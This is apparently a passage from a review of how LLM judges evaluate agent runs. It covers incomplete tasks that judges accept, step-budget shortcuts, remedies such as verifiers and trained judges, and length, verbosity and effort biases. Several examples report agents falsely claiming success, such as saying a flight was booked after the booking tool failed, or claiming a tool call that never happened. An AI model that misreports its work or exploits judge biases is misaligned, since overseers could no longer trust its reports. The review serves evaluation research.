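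These figures show which errors are common, but not that judges are especially bad at spotting incomplete tasks. Incomplete tasks account for about 89% of the wrong acceptances (67 of every 75). A judge that accepted failed runs at random would produce the same figure if 89% of all failed runs were incomplete. Sun and colleagues don't report that share, but it could well be that high, because most ways of failing leave something undone.

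The three-to-one ratio also partly reflects the test set, which has more failures than successes. After adjustment for this imbalance, the judges were about 2.3 times as likely to accept a failure as to reject a success. The strongest judge, Claude Opus 4.8, made the two errors at nearly equal rates, accepting 11.1% of failures and rejecting 8.9% of successes.

### The hard set

Sun and colleagues also built a harder subset of 284 runs, mostly ones on which their human annotators had disagreed. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, corrected 18 labels, and kept the runs that were difficult for a good reason, typically failures that read like completed tasks or successes that the agent reached by a convoluted path. They chose about 70 failures for every 30 successes.

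Every judge did much worse on this subset. The average accuracy was 52%, and the best judge scored 69.7%, exactly what a judge would get by always answering "fail":

| Accuracy | Full set | Hard set | All other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 1,019 | 284 | 735 |
| Always answering "fail" | 56.8% | 69.7% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 39.4% | about 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | about 97% |

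Claude Opus 4.8 tied with "always fail" by coincidence. It accepted 60 of the 86 successes and rejected 138 of the 198 failures, for 198 correct verdicts. Rejecting every run also gives 198 correct verdicts, one for each failure. But Claude Opus 4.8 had a balanced accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 50% for rejecting every run, so it could tell many of the successes from the failures.

The last column, which follows from the other two by subtraction, shows that outside the hard set, the much older GPT-4o was about as accurate as the best judge in the study. Almost all of the difference between them came from the hard runs, where GPT-4o accepted 164 of the 198 failures. This is partly by design, since the hard set collects runs on which people disagreed. Still, the accuracy a developer gets from a judge will depend heavily on how many such runs the agent produces.

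If convincing failures are more common among long runs, they could partly explain why judges are less accurate on those runs. It is unclear whether they are more common, because Sun and colleagues don't report how long the runs in the hard set are.

### Runs that hit their step budget

On AgentRewardBench, more than half of the 1,302 runs reached the maximum number of steps. Rosset and colleagues split the original human labels by how the run ended:

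| | Success | Failure | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the step budget | 44 | 663 | 707 | 6.2% |
| Agent stopped by itself | 312 | 283 | 595 | 52.4% |

Because 94% of the capped runs failed, a judge can do well on them without assessing the work. Suppose a judge rejects every run that hit the budget and accepts every run that the agent ended. It would accept 312 of the 356 successes and reject 663 of the 946 failures, for a sensitivity of 88%, a specificity of 70% and a balanced accuracy of 79%. The GPT-4o judge that read the log and the last page did only about six points better, with a balanced accuracy of about 85% on the test runs.

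A judge can use this shortcut even if it isn't told the budget. A capped run often has no closing message and may end in the middle of a step. A judge that has learned to associate these signs with failure will usually be right.

It will be wrong about the 44 runs, 12% of all successes in the collection, in which the agent reached the goal but did not stop. The agent may have been checking its work, or may not have recognised that it was done. *Done, But Not Sure* reports that agents that end with a correct report do so soon after reaching the goal. This makes it more likely that the agent did not recognise it was done, at least for embodied agents.

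Whether a run that hits its limit can still succeed depends on the task. If the user asked for an address and the agent found it but never sent it, the user has nothing, and the run is a failure under the rules Sun and colleagues set for OSReward. If the user asked the agent to post a comment and it did, the comment is there even if the agent never said so. A judge should therefore treat a missing final message as decisive only if the task required one.

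The 44 successes may also explain the steep fall in sensitivity in the "longest or capped" third of AgentRewardBench runs, since the published figures for that group fit exactly 44 successes. If these are the same runs, the fall shows how judges treat successful runs that hit the budget, and it is not evidence about long runs that the agent ended itself. They might not be the same runs, because the 707 capped runs make up more than half of the collection, not a third. But with so many capped runs, most of the longest runs were probably capped too.

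The shortcut should matter less on three other web benchmarks, where Rosset and colleagues found that between 3.4% and 17.0% of runs ended before the agent stopped.

#### What the relabelled runs show

Rosset and colleagues also had an expert check 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original annotators had labelled as successes, and the expert disagreed with 8 of the labels. This doesn't cast doubt on the 94% figure, because the agent had ended all 30 runs itself and none had hit the budget. In one run, the user wanted the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

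The expert considered 8 of the 30 runs labelled as successes (27%) to be failures. Rosset and colleagues call this a false-positive rate, but it is a share of labelled successes, not of actual failures. With 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 44%, and the figure depends on one expert's view of what counts as success.

If 27% of the 312 labelled successes were really failures, the success rate among runs that the agent ended would drop from 52% to about 38%, still far above the 6% for capped runs. Nobody has rechecked the labels of the capped runs. If annotators also treated the cut-off as a sign of failure, the capped runs may include more than 44 successes, and judges that wrongly rejected the mislabelled ones would have been scored as correct.

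### Remedies

#### Checking completion explicitly

Sun and colleagues suggest telling the judge to verify that the task is complete. They expect this to help more than combining several judges, but they did not test it.

The closest evidence comes from the Universal Verifier, the system that Rosset and colleagues built. It works through a run in several stages:

1. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it reads the run.
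2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each.
3. It scores the criteria, once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, to expose claims that the screenshots contradict.
4. It looks for unwanted side effects, then gives a separate verdict on the outcome.

Writing the criteria first matters because a model that has already seen the run may choose requirements that the agent happened to meet. The number of requests grows with the length of the run, since each screenshot needs its own. One run with 47 screenshots took 65 requests.

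Rosset and colleagues compared the system with WebJudge, which also selects relevant screenshots, using GPT-5.2 for both. They had two sets of runs by a small web agent, one of 140 runs with in-house labels and one of 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web with labels from outside annotators:

| | Sensitivity, in-house set | Specificity, in-house set | Sensitivity, outside set | Specificity, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
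| WebJudge | 43% | 93% | 71% | 74% |
| Universal Verifier | 68% | 99% | 69% | 92% |

The new system accepted fewer failures on both sets, but both comparisons are probably biased in its favour. Rosset and colleagues refined its design on the in-house runs, and the annotators who labelled the outside set had already seen its verdicts and reasons.

The annotators had also judged the same runs before seeing the verdict. The Universal Verifier rejected 62% of the runs they labelled as successes before seeing it, and 35% of those they labelled as successes afterwards. The share of failures it accepted hardly changed, from 5% to 4%. Annotators changed their judgement of the outcome in 34 cases, 31 of them from success to failure.

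Some of these changes were clearly right. In one run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user, and the annotator had at first given the agent too much credit for reaching the correct page. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation. Either way, people also overlook unfinished work, so human labels are not a perfect check on false successes.

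These results support checking each requirement against the screenshots, but they don't isolate the effect of asking the judge about completion. A simple test would add only that question to an ordinary judge's prompt and measure the change in sensitivity and specificity.

#### Learning the criteria from labelled runs

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricForge, a method in which a model writes the judge's criteria. The judge first applies a general set of criteria to runs with known outcomes. The model then reads the runs that the judge got wrong and revises the criteria. After several rounds, the version that produces verdicts closest to the labels on a separate set of runs becomes the judge's fixed instructions.

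Quinn and colleagues tested it on 62 customer-service runs from τ-bench, of which 10 had succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was both the agent and the judge:

| Criteria | Successes accepted (of 10) | Failures accepted (of 52) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2 | 9 | 72.6% |
| RubricForge | 2 | 6 | 77.4% |

The new criteria prevented three wrong acceptances and caused no new errors. In one of the three, a booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The judge with the general criteria accepted the agent's claim.

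Wrong acceptances fell from nine to six, a fall of a third rather than the fall of about half that Quinn and colleagues report. The two judges differed by only three runs, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.248). Both judges also missed eight of the ten successes, so neither was much use for measuring a success rate. A judge that rejected every run would have been more accurate than either, at 83.9%.

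One of the learned criteria requires that the agent fulfilled the request and that the user confirmed it. When Quinn and colleagues removed this criterion, the judge accepted seven failed runs instead of six. This directly measures the effect of something like a completion check, but the difference is only one run.

Neither judge accepted any of the 17 failures in the longest third of runs, so the method had no wrong acceptances to reduce there. In the shortest third, the number of accepted failures fell from five to three. On OSWorld, by contrast, long runs had more wrong acceptances. The sample is too small to show much about length in general, but the result fits the finding that agents often claim success early on easy tasks.

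#### Training the judge on false successes

Sun and colleagues trained a judge for this purpose, OS-Shepherd, in two sizes. They first had several strong judges assess a large pool of runs and kept about 97,000 examples on which the judges agreed almost unanimously. They trained the model on these, then in a short second stage on about 3,100 runs, most of them false successes that it had judged correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

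| | Sensitivity, full set | Specificity, full set | Sensitivity, hard set | Specificity, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before training | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

On the full set, the smaller model went from accepting about 232 failures to accepting 81, while the successes it rejected rose from about 5 to 59. Its balanced accuracy still rose from 79.4% to 86.3%. The larger model gained only two points on the full set and four on the hard set, so its training mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

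Sun and colleagues say the same about the second stage of training, which made the judge stricter but left its overall ability to tell successes from failures roughly unchanged. On three benchmarks OS-Shepherd had not been trained on, including OSWorld, it again caught more failures, with about the same balanced accuracy as before.

A stricter judge may do worse on capped runs, since a success that looks unfinished resembles the failures the judge was trained to reject. Sun and colleagues don't report results for capped runs or by run length. The training examples were also mostly short, with a median of 12 steps and 90% at 25 or fewer, while runs in OSReward can reach 100.

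#### Recording why the run ended

The software that runs an agent can normally detect whether the agent declared success, gave up, ran out of steps or crashed. In OSReward, for example, the desktop agents have separate actions for "done" and "fail". Saving this information takes almost no effort. *CodeActionBench* counts missing claims separately from wrong ones, because an agent that is cut off had no chance to give its own assessment.

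Telling the judge why a record ends abruptly could help or hurt its accuracy. A note that software shortened the record should keep the judge from counting the abrupt ending against the agent. A note that the run hit its budget might lead the judge to reject the run automatically, and on AgentRewardBench rejecting such runs would be right 94% of the time. No published experiment seems to have measured either effect. Researchers could test this by having a judge score the same capped runs with and without the note, with enough successful runs in the sample to detect a change in sensitivity.

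The information is useful even if the judge never sees it, because evaluators can then report accuracy separately for each kind of ending.

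## Whether judges prefer longer answers

If judges reward length for its own sake, an agent can raise its success rate just by writing a longer final answer. Researchers often describe this verbosity bias as a general property of LLM judges. Most of the evidence comes from judges comparing two chatbot answers to the same question, and recent results differ on how strong the bias is and even on whether judges favor longer or shorter answers.

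### The early experiments

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced a test that used 23 chatbot answers containing a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the new list was placed in front of the old one. A judge failed if it preferred the answer that listed everything twice. Even in 2023, the bias depended heavily on the model. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, give failure rates of below 10% for GPT-4 (at most two of the 23 answers) and above 90% for GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 (at least 21 each).

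In an experiment by Saito and colleagues, however, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer of two answers, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers had a small chatbot write 100 answers to each of three prompts, such as a request for a travel blog about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of them. They ran each pair in both orders and counted a draw if the two verdicts disagreed.

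*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports a similar result for debates between models. The researchers told the debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge rated longer arguments more highly, even though the shorter ones were more truthful.

### Why a preference for length isn't enough

Saito and colleagues point out that their first experiment doesn't prove a bias, because the longer blog posts may have been better. A travel post that describes four sights is probably more useful than one that describes two. A judge that chose based only on usefulness would then pick the longer post most of the time.

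People also tend to prefer longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, reports a strong correlation between answer length and win rate on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, for both human annotators and LLM judges. Some of the human preference may be a bias, but a judge must choose the longer answer fairly often to match human verdicts on these questions.

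Hu and colleagues split an answer's win rate into the answer's desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information it contains, which does. On their account, long answers win mainly because they contain more information. Whether this is a bias depends on whether the user wanted the information. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), Borisov, Gröger and colleagues later described a way to separate the useful part of an answer from the unnecessary part. For "What is the capital of Australia?", anything after "Canberra" is probably unnecessary. For a travel blog, nobody can say exactly where the useful part ends.

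### Three ways to test for the bias

Researchers have three main ways to separate length from quality.

One way to test whether judges prefer longer answers is to pad an answer with filler and ask the judge to compare the padded version with the original. An unbiased judge should call a tie or prefer the original. It is hard to ensure that the filler adds nothing useful, since a rephrased explanation might help some readers.

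The second test is to cut a complete answer short. The longer answer is then better, so a good judge should choose it. But a judge that always chooses the longer answer will also get every pair right, so this test can't detect verbosity bias. It is still useful with the padding test because it can show whether a judge that ignores filler also ignores missing content.

The third uses ordinary answers that people have already compared. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, define length bias as

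LB = (accuracy when the better answer is longer) − (accuracy when the better answer is shorter)

where "better" means the answer that people preferred. A positive value means that the judge does worse when it has to choose the shorter answer.

In an invented example, people have compared 100 pairs of answers and preferred the longer one in 70. Two judges then compare the same pairs:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
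|---|---|---|
| Correct when the longer answer is better (of 70) | 63 | 63 |
| Correct when the shorter answer is better (of 30) | 27 | 18 |
| Times it chose the longer answer | 66 | 75 |
| Length bias | 90% − 90% = 0 | 90% − 60% = 30 points |

Judge A chose the longer answer in 63 pairs where it was better and 3 where it wasn't, or 66% of all pairs. It was equally accurate whether the longer or the shorter answer was better, so the 66% is not evidence of a preference for length. Judge B chose the longer answer only nine more times than Judge A, but all nine extra choices were mistakes.

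Saito and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to conversations that people had ranked by helpfulness. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both agreed with people less often when people had preferred the shorter conversation. The bias score was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, where zero would mean that a model agreed with people equally often whether they had preferred the shorter or the longer conversation.

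#### Errors in the human labels

This third test also has a weakness, because errors in the human labels can create a gap even for a perfect judge. Suppose that the longer answer is truly better in 80 of 100 pairs, and that people mislabel 10% of all pairs. They then mark the shorter answer as better in 26 pairs, 18 correctly and 8 by mistake. A perfect judge agrees with only 18 of those 26 labels (69%) but with 72 of the other 74 (97%), so it appears to have a length bias of 28 points.

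The effect is much smaller when the groups are closer in size. If the longer answer is truly better in 60 of the 100 pairs, the same error rate produces a gap of only about 7 points. In the data that Saito and colleagues used, people tended to prefer the longer conversation, so label errors probably explain some of the scores they reported. Label errors can't easily explain the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, since both were scored against the same labels.

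One way to avoid this problem is to look only at pairs that people rated as equal. *AudioJudge* (2025) does this with spoken chatbot responses, and every audio model it tested preferred the longer response significantly more often than the shorter one. These ties made up only about 20% of the pairs, and the extra length did not favour any particular chatbot, so the judges still ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order as people did.

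### Removing the effect of length from a score

If judges do prefer longer answers, evaluators can try to correct for this bias afterwards. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's score is its win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily developers could manipulate this score. Telling the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50.0% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%.

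Their correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

P(model m wins) = logistic( θₘ − θ_b + φ · tanh( (Lₘ − L_b) / s ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The logistic function turns the sum in the brackets into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The sum has three parts:

- θₘ − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline b.
- The middle term is the effect of length. Lₘ and L_b are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and φ measures how strongly the judge's choices follow length. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
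- The last term allows for the difficulty γₓ of instruction x, which may affect the two models differently.

Dubois and colleagues fit this equation to the judge's choices, set the length term to zero, and recalculate the win rate. The result is an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose, for illustration, that θₘ − θ_b is −0.4, φ is 1, and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted win rate is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model seems better than the baseline only because its answer is longer.

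#### What the correction changed

The corrected score is much harder to manipulate, though it still moves a little:

| Win rate against the baseline | Concise | Normal | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, uncorrected | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, uncorrected | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

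The remaining differences may be justified. A model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful, and its corrected score should then be lower.

The correction also made the ranking of 38 models agree more closely with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a change of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the increase is real, the judge gave more weight to length than the voters did. One older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places.

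However, a regression can't separate useful length from filler. If a model writes more on the instructions where it has more to contribute, and wins those comparisons for that reason, φ will include part of the effect of the better content, and the correction will remove that part.

The reverse problem can give a model undeserved credit. A developer could cut answers short whenever the model was doing badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and removing the length term would cancel them. Dubois and colleagues guard against this by penalising large values of φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model's quality first.

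### The results from 2026

Two newer studies have tested current and recent judges, and they seem to contradict each other.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used both padding and truncation. The padding test has 50 pairs of answers, with the shorter versions averaging 64 words and the longer ones 178. A model wrote the longer versions to add elaboration but no new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The truncation test pairs each of 25 answers, averaging 485 words, with a copy cut to about 40% of its length.

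| Judge | Padding, basic prompt | Padding, step-by-step prompt | Complete answer chosen over truncated one, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, three judges preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. One passage in Soumik still says that all five preferred shorter answers, which contradicts these corrected results. All five nearly always rated truncated answers as worse, so GPT-4o and Claude weren't simply ignoring length or content.

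The smaller scores are weak evidence of bias. If a judge never called a tie, a score of +0.40 would mean it chose the longer answer 35 times and the shorter one 15 times, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A score of −0.12 would mean 22 longer and 28 shorter, which could easily happen with no bias. If the judge did call some ties, the same score would be somewhat stronger evidence. The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer answer was not the one meant to contain filler.

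#### The effect of the prompt

Changing the prompt had a large effect on GPT-4o. When Soumik asked it to analyse the answers step by step before choosing, its score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. A third set-up, which added five scoring criteria and ran each pair in both orders, gave +0.28 for GPT-4o and +0.14 for Claude. The criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which could encourage a judge to reward elaboration. But they can't be the main reason GPT-4o's score rose, since it had already reached +0.26 without them.

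The third set-up also raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. So the prompt that makes a judge agree most with people isn't necessarily the one that makes it favor longer answers least.

Formatting influenced most of these judges more than length did. When Soumik gave them two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold text, four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Long chatbot answers often have more formatting, so some of the apparent preference for length in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for lists and headings.

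#### A near-zero result for 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. They found that every correlation was below 0.011, and they suggest that evaluators who use standard comparison prompts no longer need to make verbosity bias a priority.

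Newer models can't explain the difference from Soumik's results, because all five of Soumik's judges are among the 21:

| Judge | Soumik, preference for the longer answer | Norman and colleagues, correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

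The two columns measure different things. In the padding test, the answers are meant to have equal content, so a judge has little except length and style to go on. The answers in MT-Bench differ in quality, and a judge that prefers the longer of two equally good answers may still choose mostly on quality when one is clearly better. We therefore expect the correlation to be weaker than the padding scores.

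But the correlation shouldn't be close to zero, because people also choose the longer answer more often on MT-Bench. Suppose that people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs, and that a judge agrees with them 85% of the time regardless of length. The judge then chooses the longer answer in 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15, or 57% of pairs. If we count only which answer is longer and not by how much, this gives a correlation of 0.14 for a judge with no length bias. A judge with a true correlation of zero would choose the shorter answer more often than people do.

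The values are also closer to zero than expected by chance. Even if verdicts were unrelated to length, a correlation over 2,391 pairs would typically be about 0.02 above or below zero. All 21 values are within about 0.01 of zero, and 18 of them are below 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so their values would tend to be similar, but it is still surprising that they are all so close to zero.

Norman and colleagues' result may come from how the calculation combines the two orders in which each judge saw a pair of answers. If swapping the answers changes the sign of the verdict but not the sign of the length difference, the two orders cancel out, and any consistent judge will score almost exactly zero. This is a guess, but anyone could check it against the individual verdicts that Norman and colleagues plan to release. Until then, their result is weak evidence that the bias has disappeared.

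Norman and colleagues caution against generalising, since they used one prompt and one measure. They also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several newer models. These models might judge differently with reasoning turned on, since GPT-4o's score changed a lot when Soumik asked it to reason first.

In these tests, some LLM judges preferred padded answers and others didn't, and the size and direction of the preference could change with the prompt. A developer who needs to know whether a judge prefers longer answers has to test that judge with the prompt it will use.

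### Reward models that prefer concise answers

A reward model is a judge that gives each answer a numerical score, which developers use to train chatbots. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. They counted how often each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. A model without a length bias should do this equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded.

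All five showed a significant difference. An older model, based on DeBERTa, was no better than chance when both answers were short, but usually chose correctly when the correct answer was padded. Its preference for length made it look more accurate because the long answer was always the correct one. If the incorrect answer had been padded instead, the same preference would have led it to choose wrongly. Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and Lee in which GPT-4 preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones.

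Several newer models instead did better when the correct answer was concise, and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues argue that this overcorrected. A small model wrote the longer versions, so mistakes it introduced while padding them could also explain part of the drop in accuracy.

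Fein and colleagues could reduce both kinds of bias without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. They averaged these lists over the padded answers and over the concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length one to get a direction p. They then removed the part of h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (pᵀh)p

The score computed from h′ depends much less on whether the answer is padded. The gap between padded and concise answers shrank regardless of its original direction, and accuracy on the concise answers did not fall. Computing this score requires access to the model's internal values, so a developer who uses a commercial judge through an online service can't do it.

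### When the longer answer is also more informative

Equalising length doesn't remove every bias that looks like a preference for length. Zou and colleagues studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the user asks for the name of a park, which the image doesn't show. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible. The other gives a name that it says is written on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the image didn't show the name.

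Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. They had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image, and compared the judges' accuracy in two groups:

IB = (accuracy when the better answer is more informative) − (accuracy when the better answer is less informative)

As a judge, GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a difference of 59.0 points. Its length bias on the same benchmark was 32.9 points. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the informativeness bias fell to 44.6 points, so length accounts for only part of it. (GPT-4o's own opinion of what is informative determined the groups, which may have inflated its score, but the other judges also showed large differences.)

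The problem was hard to see in GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 66.5%, because the less informative answer was better in only 32% of pairs. If it had been better in half of them, GPT-4o would have scored about 56%.

Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one point, which suggests that it judged mostly from the text. Judges of agent runs may make a similar mistake when they accept an agent's false claim of success. In both cases, a detailed false claim can be more persuasive than a brief true one.

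Zou and colleagues had more success by making the judge check the claims first. The judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrected versions into one reference, and then compares the original answers with that reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. Its informativeness bias fell to 44.8 points and its length bias to 20.3, although the method doesn't target length.

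### Judging one answer at a time

In almost all of these experiments, the judge picks the better of two answers, so the results may not carry over to judges that accept or reject one run at a time. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 rated shorter summaries higher for faithfulness and coverage, mainly when it scored each summary separately.

A preference for longer answers probably affects pass-or-fail verdicts less than comparisons between answers. When two answers are equally good, even a slight preference for length can decide the result. A judge checking whether the agent found the correct price has a more definite question to answer, and an extra paragraph shouldn't change the verdict. The effect could be larger for research reports, where the judge has to decide whether an answer is complete enough.

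If the bias affects such verdicts, judges will apply a lower standard to long answers, which will raise sensitivity and lower specificity. To test this, a researcher could pad the final answers of successful and failed runs without changing their claims, keep the rest of each trajectory the same, and count how many verdicts change in each group.

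## Whether judges favour longer runs and notice wasted steps

An agent can post an offer for a Pixel phone in five steps. If it takes nine, it may have reloaded the page to confirm that the offer appeared, opened the wrong listing and gone back, or scrolled up and down for no reason. Extra steps can therefore be useful checks, recoveries from mistakes or waste, so preferring longer runs isn't the same as preferring longer answers.

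Three tendencies can make a judge too generous to a long run. It may reward extra steps for their own sake, believe the agent's account of what the steps achieved, or overlook waste and rate a clumsy run as highly as an efficient one. There is good evidence that judges believe false accounts, since most of their errors on OSReward came from accepting incomplete tasks. There is much less evidence that they reward extra steps for their own sake. Whether they notice waste depends heavily on the model, and some judges report loops that experts don't see.

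### Padded runs

Adding filler to an answer leaves the rest of the judge's input unchanged, but adding steps to a run can push other evidence out. If an experimenter adds five pointless steps to the end of a run, a judge that receives only the last five screenshots may not see the result. It could then reject the run because evidence is missing, rather than because it prefers shorter runs. Adding the steps near the start would avoid this problem.

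The right verdict also depends on what the judge is asked. A padded copy of a successful run has still succeeded, so a pass-or-fail judge should accept both versions. In a comparison, the original is better only if efficiency counts. If only the outcome counts, neither version is better, and a judge that has to choose isn't biased if it picks the padded copy half the time.

*BabelJudge* tests judges on pairs of trajectories. Its software damages a copy of a correct trajectory and counts the original as the better of the two, so nobody has to label the pairs. There are nine kinds of damage, such as corrupting the input to a tool, swapping one tool for another or removing steps. The most relevant here are padding the run with useless steps and cutting it at the midpoint. As with single answers, both tests are needed, because a judge that chose by length alone would pick the original in only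 one of them.

The order of the two runs also matters. If the padded copy always came first, a judge that favours whatever it reads first would seem to favour padding. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this, but we can still learn little about length bias from a judge whose verdicts depend mostly on order. When *BabelJudge* tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on pairs of single answers in Swahili, 66% of the verdicts were correct, but the model chose the same answer in both orders for only 48% of the pairs.

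*BabelJudge* is a single-author preprint, and its main results are for this one small model judging single answers in four languages, so they don't show how stronger judges treat padded runs. Artificial padding may also be easier to spot than real waste. When a real agent wastes steps, its reasoning usually shows why, for example because it misread a page and tried again, while inserted steps have no such explanation.

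### Credit for unnecessary effort

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more realistic evidence, using 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that call software tools. About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts. The rest contain deliberate faults, including unnecessary tool calls and exact repeats of a call that has just failed. Judges compared each pair in both orders. The better and worse runs have nearly the same average length in every scenario except one on refusing harmful requests, so a judge can't do well by always choosing the longer run.

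Wang and colleagues describe an "effort bias". In one scenario, the available tools are irrelevant to the request or the necessary tool is missing, so the agent should answer directly or say that it can't help. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary calls. When a tool returned an error, judges tended to give credit for any retry, even one that repeated the failed call exactly. When the user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often favoured an agent that had successfully carried out the original plan.

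These are descriptions of the judges' mistakes, not measurements of how often judges reward pointless effort. The published accuracies cover all the faults in a scenario together:

| Judge | Irrelevant or missing tools | Recovery from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen-Plus | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 52.6% | 58.8% |

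In the recovery scenario, the most common fault among the worse runs is repeating a failed call. A judge that gave every retry equal credit would therefore score only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and most of these judges score clearly higher. They may sometimes reward a pointless retry, but they usually pick the run that recovers better.

The evidence from the other scenario is harder to interpret. The most common fault there is that the agent claims to have used a tool it never called. A judge that prefers such a run is accepting a false claim, and the run contains no extra step to reward. The user's request and the run together also average only about 360 tokens, excluding the list of tools that both runs share. An effort bias on runs this short may not carry over to runs with hundreds of steps.

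The labels could also hide part of the bias. A panel of three language models scored the runs, and another model later checked the pairs and removed those on which it disagreed. If these models also overvalue effort, some pairs will have the wrong label and others will be missing, and the judges will look less biased than they are.

Judges' accuracy in comparing runs was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. A preference for the longer run is unlikely to explain the drop, since the two runs in a pair usually have similar lengths. However, the longest group must be small, because runs average under 7,000 tokens in every scenario and very few pairs can add up to 32,000.

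### Loops

In AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues directly tested whether judges notice wasted steps by comparing the judges' answers about loops with those of experts. The experts found a loop in about 53% of the test runs.

When they varied the final page that a GPT-4o mini judge received, its ability to detect loops changed a great deal. The last column here is calculated from the precision and recall figures:

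| Final page | Looping runs flagged | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and screenshot | 16.8% | about 2% |
| Screenshot only | 18.5% | about 2% |
| Tree only | 46.4% | about 14% |
| Neither | 59.1% | about 19% |

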